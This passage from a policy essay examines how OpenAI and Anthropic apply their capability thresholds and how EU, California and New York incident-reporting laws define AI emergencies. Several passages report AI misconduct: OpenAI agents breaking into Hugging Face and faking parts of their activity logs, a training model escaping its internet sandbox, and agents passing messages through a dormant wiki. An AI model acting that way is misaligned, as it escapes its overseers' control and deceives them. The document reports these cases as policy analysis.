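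At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the framework, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so OpenAI can end the halt by writing that standard. A review on the watchdog site ailabwatch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The reviewer also thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards mostly left out how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked.

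OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Certain scores, set in advance, suggest that the model may have reached a threshold. The group can decide whether the model has crossed it or ask for deeper testing. It considers the test scores, but under the framework its finding is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must verify the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

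Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of security measures and protections against misuse. When a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching level in place. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safety work fell behind. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had passed a threshold.

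Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced much of this on 24 February 2026. The policy now centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and risk reports, with provision for outside review. It still contains thresholds, and Anthropic still decides for itself whether it has met them.

### The main decisions

The companies announced four of these eight decisions when releasing a model, which normally comes with a safety document called a system card.

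| Date | Decision | Evidence | Duty attached | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution | It could no longer clearly rule out dangerous help with weapons | Stronger security against theft; blocks on weapons-related misuse | Released the model with both |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology | No definitive proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm | Safeguards before release; tighter security | Released it with safeguards |
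| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | No definitive proof | Safeguards before release; tighter security | Released it with safeguards |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers | None from this threshold | Published the finding in the system card |
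| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Extra safeguards during development | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| August 2026 | Anthropic did not count its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research as met | Progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" | None from this threshold | Published a risk report |
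| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | Working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system | Safeguards during development; a halt until a Critical standard exists | Released it from 3 September with limits on its cyber abilities |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic found the acceleration threshold met | Its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress | Wider monitoring, security research and tests of its models' behaviour | Said it was "evaluating the implications" |

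### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for its earlier models, that the model could give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model could give such help. OpenAI gave much the same reason for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

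Officials discussing Rwanda treated doubt as a reason to wait, whereas under the companies' rule doubt is enough to trigger the duty. A developer that wants to avoid the duty must show that its model falls below the threshold. This rule makes sense when one kind of mistake does far more damage than the other. Suppose safeguards cost C, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do harm H. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C/H. If H is a hundred times C, any probability above one per cent is enough.

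These three decisions are the best evidence that attaching a duty to a label doesn't always delay the label's use. Both companies could have used inconclusive test results as a respectable excuse to say nothing, but neither did.

But the duties were manageable. A company can release a model at the High level as long as it has the safeguards, and under OpenAI's framework, staff should start on them once a model seems likely to reach a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out its biology safeguards in June 2025, a month before it applied the "High" label. When it applied the label, it had already done much of the work and could launch the product the same day. The label may even have served as advertising for the model's capabilities.

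### Astra and the duty to halt

GPT-6 Astra was a harder test, because the Critical level carries a more demanding duty. In early August 2026, internal tests showed a large advance in programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it published that conclusion the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act through software tools.

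OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the burden of some of these duties. Monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

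The label only partly explains these pauses. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The measures of 7 August are better evidence of a label's effects, because OpenAI tied them directly to its assessment of Astra.

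On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, on strong evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. Working with experts, Astra also built an attack that broke out of a well-defended browser's protections and another that took full control of an operating system.

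OpenAI announced in the same document that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released what it called its most capable broadly deployed model yet. Initially, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

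It is hard to say whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. It never announced a complete stop to Astra's development. On 18 August, some Astra training and testing that already met the new security requirements was continuing, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the Critical standard the framework had called for. On 1 September it also said that its safeguards had to cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, but the announcement gave no general standard that an outsider could use to check those safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, but OpenAI did not state what rate a Critical model needed.

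The wording of the August statement mattered because the framework calls for extra safeguards when a company forecast puts a model at Critical, but for a halt only once the model reaches that threshold. For the 25 days in which OpenAI said only that it "cannot rule out" the level, it had a reason to keep working under restrictions. When it did declare the level, it also declared the safeguards sufficient, so the duty to halt never publicly applied. The delay also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI used those weeks to gather more evidence. Either way, the company was open about the possible danger and acted on it, unlike the American government in April and May 1994.

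### How long Anthropic took to declare faster research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two. For the second route, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

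Outsiders questioned Anthropic's assessment for months before the company changed it. In May, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the risk report Anthropic had issued in February. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR (2026) thought the sample and questions too weak to provide much evidence. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research progress, but Anthropic plainly knew that AI was speeding up its work.

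The August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July, put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

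METR published a second study the same day, 5 November, after about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives its main estimate, that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR believed that AI had caused most of the acceleration. It also warned that the gains might be confined to well-specified tasks, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

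Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, 118 days after the July date. That figure probably overstates the delay, because Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. But the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and Anthropic based its finding on such an expectation. The delay should therefore run from the day Anthropic first forecast a doubling. Outsiders cannot identify that day, because Anthropic removed the forecasts, along with other evidence, from METR's study.

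METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. The argument is reasonable, but the cuts leave the public unable to check when the company should have spoken.

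Anthropic made the declaration in papers it had to file before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of them. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the same change and gives 19 November as the planned first day of trading. American investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of such papers, so Anthropic may have published the finding as much because of securities law as because of its safety policy.

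The finding required little of Anthropic. The policy calls for the company to record critical AI development work, monitor it for threats, including threats from its own models, and invest in security and in testing how its models behave. It also calls for the company's internal testers to be better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met that goal for weapons-related safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before the finding. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

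### Admitting the facts and withholding the label

Anthropic's public August report is the closest the companies have come to the "acts of genocide" formula, because it gave a true description that kept the company just outside the category. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the underlying figure was 1.97, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. However, the figure was uncertain and the threshold had other conditions, so Anthropic was not denying something it knew to be true.

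Anthropic's finding on Claude Mythos 5 in June is more defensible. In the system card for that model and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Helping a well-funded group differs from making a new kind of weapon possible, whereas Christopher's lawyers could find no such difference between "genocide" and "acts of genocide".

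Anthropic also issued two documents in November that seem to conflict. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said it did not think the model met the acceleration threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing the next day, it declared the threshold met. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the card covered a single model and the filing covered where the company's research was heading. But someone who read only the card would have got the wrong impression.

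### Removing the promise to pause

The strongest evidence of evasion is that Anthropic, in version 3.0 of its policy, dropped its commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models. It did so 259 days before it found that it had met the acceleration threshold.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the new policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", as quoted in *The pause Anthropic deleted* on the anonymous site Mentat. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

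The argument has some force. If other companies would take Anthropic's place, Anthropic would lose money and influence by pausing without delaying dangerous models by much. A pause might also leave the most capable models with less careful developers. But Anthropic already had competitors and faced little regulation when it made the promise in 2023. Competition had since become more intense, and the company's own models had come closer to the point where the promise might require a pause. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

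Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic did at least announce that its rule had changed and give reasons, whereas the Obama administration left the coup law as it was and declined to say whether it applied to Egypt.

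Under the old policy, the November finding would have obliged Anthropic to check whether it had the safeguards required at that threshold, and to pause if it did not. The new policy allowed it to say that it had met the threshold and keep working while it evaluated the implications. This probably made the finding easier to announce, though the approaching share sale could instead explain the announcement.

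The companies have changed other parts of their policies close to important decisions:

- Anthropic revised its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop.
- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates since the previous report to both the acceleration threshold and the threshold for novel weapons. A reader who wants to know whether a model stayed below a threshold, or whether the threshold moved, has to compare versions of the policy. There were at least three that year, the latest of them, version 3.4, effective from 8 July.
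- OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability in April 2025. It argued that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing.

Some revision is unavoidable, because the companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had built models near them. The May 2025 change is more suspicious than the others, since it made a specific duty easier to meet about a week before the duty applied. With Astra, OpenAI left the duty to halt in place but interpreted it generously. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached that level, it was still promising a revision, and on 1 September it judged the model by the 2025 definition.

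### Pauses that no threshold required

OpenAI's most sweeping halt followed an accident on 20 September 2026, when a model in training got around the barriers meant to keep it off the internet. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published eight days after the escape, proposed that developers should have to document the safety of each major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

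Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had also delayed new models by six weeks and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. He moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than a hundred others. He said the delay was unrelated to particular incidents. The delay came soon after the acceleration finding, which may have influenced it, but the policy did not require it.

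These pauses weaken the charge that the companies avoid labels to avoid acting, because they acted without one. They also show that little of the companies' caution depends on the thresholds. A company that pauses voluntarily can decide when to resume, much as American officials kept control over aid to Niger by suspending it before they used the word "coup".

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI has also proposed common capability limits that developers could exceed only after proving they have adequate safeguards, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity,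 a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its published scores with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

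## Whether public AI emergency categories would invite the same evasion

The European Union and California have laws that define certain AI incidents and require developers to report them to a public authority. A similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

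The European and American laws mostly require paperwork. Filing a report does not oblige a company to withdraw a model or a government to take any particular action. If people avoid a label because of the duty attached to it, they should have little reason to avoid these. Yet after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a California official said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for reporting.

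### Serious incidents in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague.

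Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". More exact deadlines depend on the harm, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model
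- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

For deaths and disrupted infrastructure, the reporting period begins once there is a reasonable suspicion that the model was responsible. The developer must then send updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A separate duty in the EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk systems, but Reed Smith notes that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed part of the Act.

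The AI Office decides what happens after a report. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrective measures. In serious cases it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". The powers escalate in sequence, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and no report automatically triggers any of them.

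One of the first cases involved a dormant German-language wiki, which OpenAI agents used for two months in 2026 to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, and the company has since filed an incident report. The Commission would not disclose the filing date, so outsiders cannot judge whether the report was prompt. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody has shown measurable harm, and that the rules set no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no damage. The reporting duty also begins only once a company has put a model on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model.

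OpenAI told the AI Office about that attack too. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases.

### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and death or injury results
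- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which can share them within government, but they are exempt from the state's public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The version of the bill described in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* also requires the agency to produce an anonymised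 annual summary from 2027.

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not apply because nobody had died or been hurt, and because OpenAI's models had escaped during a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

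The second reason is less certain than the first. The Act's exclusion applies only to the category on deception, and it covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and METR's investigators later found that the agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow's answer was defensible, but a regulator who wanted a report could have argued that the test was not designed to elicit that kind of deception. The regulator would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

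Nothing suggests that Snow avoided the label to spare the state a duty, since receiving a report would have required little of it. Legislators and the governor made the more important choice earlier, when they decided what to leave out of the category. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. It would have required outside audits, a way to shut models down, and a report of each "artificial intelligence safety incident", in the words of the California Legislature's summary. Wiener thinks it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 became law only after he softened it in response to industry objections. Politicians can therefore avoid an awkward finding years in advance by defining the category too narrowly to include the event.

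OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked for a stronger SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposed amendment, which would make developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. This closely describes the July attack, and a category based on one accident may well miss accidents of other kinds.

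New York's RAISE Act uses the same term, "critical safety incident", with a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. How much stricter this is depends largely on when the 72 hours begin. According to two legal summaries from December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* and Berman and Oberfield's (2025) *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. According to CIO Dive, which cites the governor's announcement, they begin when the developer learns of it.

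If the first version is right, a company can take months to decide whether an event qualifies and still report on time. The coup law has a similar gap because it sets no deadline. New York may be able to close its gap by regulation, since *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new state office with power to make rules.

### Proposals for stronger triggers

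Several proposals would attach much heavier duties to a finding. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described "if-then commitments", such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to add safeguards or stop at a capability threshold. SB 53 partly makes such promises binding by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Because companies can be punished for breaking these promises, they also have a reason to promise less. A watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, Fortune (2026) reported in February.

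The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that scientists and former political leaders launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", or outright prohibitions on certain uses and behaviours of AI. A government that found that a developer had crossed a red line would have to stop the developer or admit that the prohibition had little force.

Emergency powers leave more to the judgement of whoever holds them. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that would have let federal officials halt dangerous AI work in an emergency. The same year, Akash Wasil and colleagues studied how the US government could prepare for three emergencies: the loss of control of an AI system, the theft of a powerful model by a foreign power, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. They focused on detecting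 the danger and planning the response, which officials can do before anyone declares an emergency.

The least demanding proposals would only bring people together. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested an international convention that would meet when AI begins to speed up its own development very quickly. In September 2026 Wiener and two other state legislators called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

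A convening rule would fill a gap, because very rapid AI progress is not an incident. AI that took over AI research might not have hurt anyone or broken into anything, so it could fall outside every category now in law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this as a problem California still has to address. If any government had such a rule, Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated research is the kind of event that could trigger a meeting.

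### A small model of the delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring an emergency forces an action that has a downside of 10 and prevents harm of 100 if the emergency is real. If the emergency is real with probability *p*, the expected benefit is 100*p*, so declaring is worthwhile once *p* passes 10 per cent.

Now suppose that the official who decides bears the whole burden of declaring, perhaps as angry companies and a damaged career, but only a fifth of the harm. Their benefit is then 20*p*, so declaring isn't worthwhile for them until *p* reaches 50 per cent. If *p* doubles every month, this delays the declaration by log₂ 5 months, or about 2.3, while *p* rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

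A label that forces only a meeting, costing 1, changes the result a great deal:

| What the declaration forces | Worth declaring for the public | Worth declaring for the official |
|---|---|---|
| An action costing 10 that averts all the harm | 10% | 50% |
| A meeting costing 1 that leads to averting all the harm | 1% | 5% |
| A meeting costing 1 that leads to averting half the harm | 2% | 10% |

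When the duty is only to hold a meeting, even this rather selfish official declares an emergency at 5 per cent, a month before the more demanding action would have been worth taking. But the official's threshold is still five times the public's in every row, because a lighter duty lowers both thresholds in proportion. That ratio shrinks only if the official bears a larger share of the harm. If blame for a missed emergency raised the share from a fifth to a half, the official would declare the emergency that requires the more demanding action at 20 per cent.

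The weakest assumption is that a meeting costs only 1. The people at the meeting must act to avert the harm, and the official will foresee this. If everyone expects them to order the costly action whatever they learn, the declaration costs 11, and the official's bar rises to 55 per cent, worse than before. If they can find out whether the emergency is real and decide not to act when it isn't, the expected cost is 1 + 10*p*, and the bar is 10 per cent.

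The model also leaves out ways to act without declaring an emergency. Delaying a label does less harm when the action goes ahead anyway, as the suspension of aid to Niger did. Sensible officials also can't expect their own estimate to keep doubling, because if they did, they would raise it at once. The estimate might keep doubling as evidence builds up in a case that turns out to be real, but it would fall in a false alarm. That possibility is a fair reason to wait if the action will work just as well later.

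Finally, an official may expect to lose more from missing an emergency than from raising a false alarm. That official would declare an emergency too early, and after too many false alarms people would learn to ignore the label.

### Ebola and the outside declarer

An obvious remedy seems to be giving the decision to a body that does not pay for the response. The World Health Organization (WHO) has this role for epidemics, and it does not pay for most of the response. Its director-general, advised by a committee of experts, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issue non-binding recommendations to governments.

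The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. On 21 June Médecins Sans Frontières, whose doctors were treating the patients, called the epidemic out of control. The director-general, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement. By then nearly a thousand people had died, and the epidemic went on to kill more than 11,000.

Internal papers obtained by the Associated Press in 2015 show that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in early June. A memo prepared for Chan on 10 June warned that the affected countries could see a declaration as a "hostile act" and might cooperate less. Officials also worried about damage to those countries' economies. Like Christopher's advisers, they were considering how others would react to the word.

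Their fears had some basis. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam's British branch, reviewed the WHO's response in 2015 and found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures the WHO had not recommended. The panel still called the delay in declaring the emergency "unjustifiable".

It is hard to know what an earlier declaration would have achieved. Foreign governments sent much more help from September, but by then American aid workers had caught the disease and a traveller had carried it to Nigeria. Both events would have alarmed those governments even without a declaration.

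The WHO did not bear the main cost of the response, but it depended on the governments that its declaration would hurt. An AI body that relied on companies for access to their models, or on ministers for its budget, would be in much the same position. An outside body can also disagree with a government's finding, as the UN commission did in 2005 when it rejected Powell's finding of genocide in Darfur.

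### Comparing the remedies

The evidence best supports making the first duty a light one. OpenAI reported both of its 2026 incidents in Europe, where a report commits a company to little, although it may have reported the wiki incident late. American officials were also quick to say "indicators of genocide" about Kosovo, though NATO was already bombing. But even reporting carries some legal risk. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and companies will notice that legal scrutiny can follow disclosure.

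Graded levels extend the idea by making each further step small. The Stocking panel recommended an intermediate level of alert for epidemics, so that the WHO would not have to choose between saying nothing and declaring a full emergency. When governments amended the rules in 2024, they instead added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency".

Officials can also use a middle level to avoid committing to a higher one. US officials used "acts of genocide" this way in 1994, and OpenAI may have used "cannot rule out" the same way with Astra. A middle level is safer if it expires, so that officials have to move up, move down or explain why they are staying.

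An outside body helps only if it can investigate independently. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A body with the AI Office's power to demand documents would not have to accept such terms. Illinois has gone further than California by requiring third-party safety audits.

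A declaring body's independence is harder to legislate, because few people have the expertise to serve on it. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California agency that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this shows bias, but a new body would have to recruit from the same group.

Deadlines have worked at least once, when Congress set one for Kerry to decide whether the Islamic State had committed genocide. A deadline has to run from an event the decider does not control. California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, which is better than the developer's own determination, though a company will discover fewer incidents if it looks less carefully.

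A deadline can also produce a hasty "no", and officials who have said no in public may be slow to change their minds, so they should have to publish their reasons. Current laws do little to require this. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, a report in New York must explain why an incident qualifies. Someone who decides that an incident does not qualify files nothing, which leaves no explanation to check. In July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made a similar complaint about OpenAI's voluntary levels. He told Fortune (2026) that if the Hugging Face attack did not count as Critical, the company needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked.

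Some reasons would have to stay secret. The statute published by Counsel Stack bars California's agency from including in its reports material that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. But a short statement of which condition an incident failed to meet would have made Snow's decision much easier to judge.

Waivers have the weakest record, since the United States was slow to declare a coup in Niger even though a waiver was available. In an AI emergency, they might still be useful for narrow exceptions, such as letting a company use a dangerous model to fix the flaws it had found.

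### The case for mandatory triggers

All these remedies make it easier to declare an emergency, but they may make the declaration matter less. The WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when it had recorded fewer than a hundred cases outside China. Most governments did little for weeks, and an independent panel later called February 2020 "a lost month". The WHO's recommendations were not binding, and governments treated them as optional. American genocide findings since 2004 have had much the same weakness.

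A mandatory trigger also gives people a reason to prepare. A company that knows it must have safeguards at a certain level can build them beforehand, as OpenAI did in biology. Preparation makes the label less burdensome, so a strict duty that everyone has expected for years may cause less delay than a vague, unexpected one.

The strongest argument that AI emergency categories would invite less evasion is that a law could make every developer stop at the same point, so a company would lose much less by admitting that it had reached that point. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because rivals would carry on without it. This competitive pressure has no close parallel in Rwanda, where the United States was not afraid that another country would gain by its intervention. The argument depends on a law that covers all the serious competitors, including foreign ones, and no such law exists.

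Buchwald warns, however, that automatic consequences put pressure on the finding that triggers them. The pressure grows with the burden of the duty. It would be strongest if the finding required a long halt to AI development, which could cost billions of dollars, on evidence that experts would probably dispute.

A reasonable compromise would make the early, minor steps automatic and leave the more disruptive ones to a decision with a deadline. A report, or a measured jump in the pace of AI research, would trigger an inspection of the company within days and a meeting of a named group of officials. The group would have a fixed period to vote on whether to restrict the model, and it would have to publish its reasons. If it failed to vote, temporary restrictions would begin. This would prevent officials from avoiding restrictions by staying silent, though they could still vote no for bad reasons.

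Nobody has tried this for AI. The nearest American precedent, the deadline for Kerry, required an evaluation but no action.
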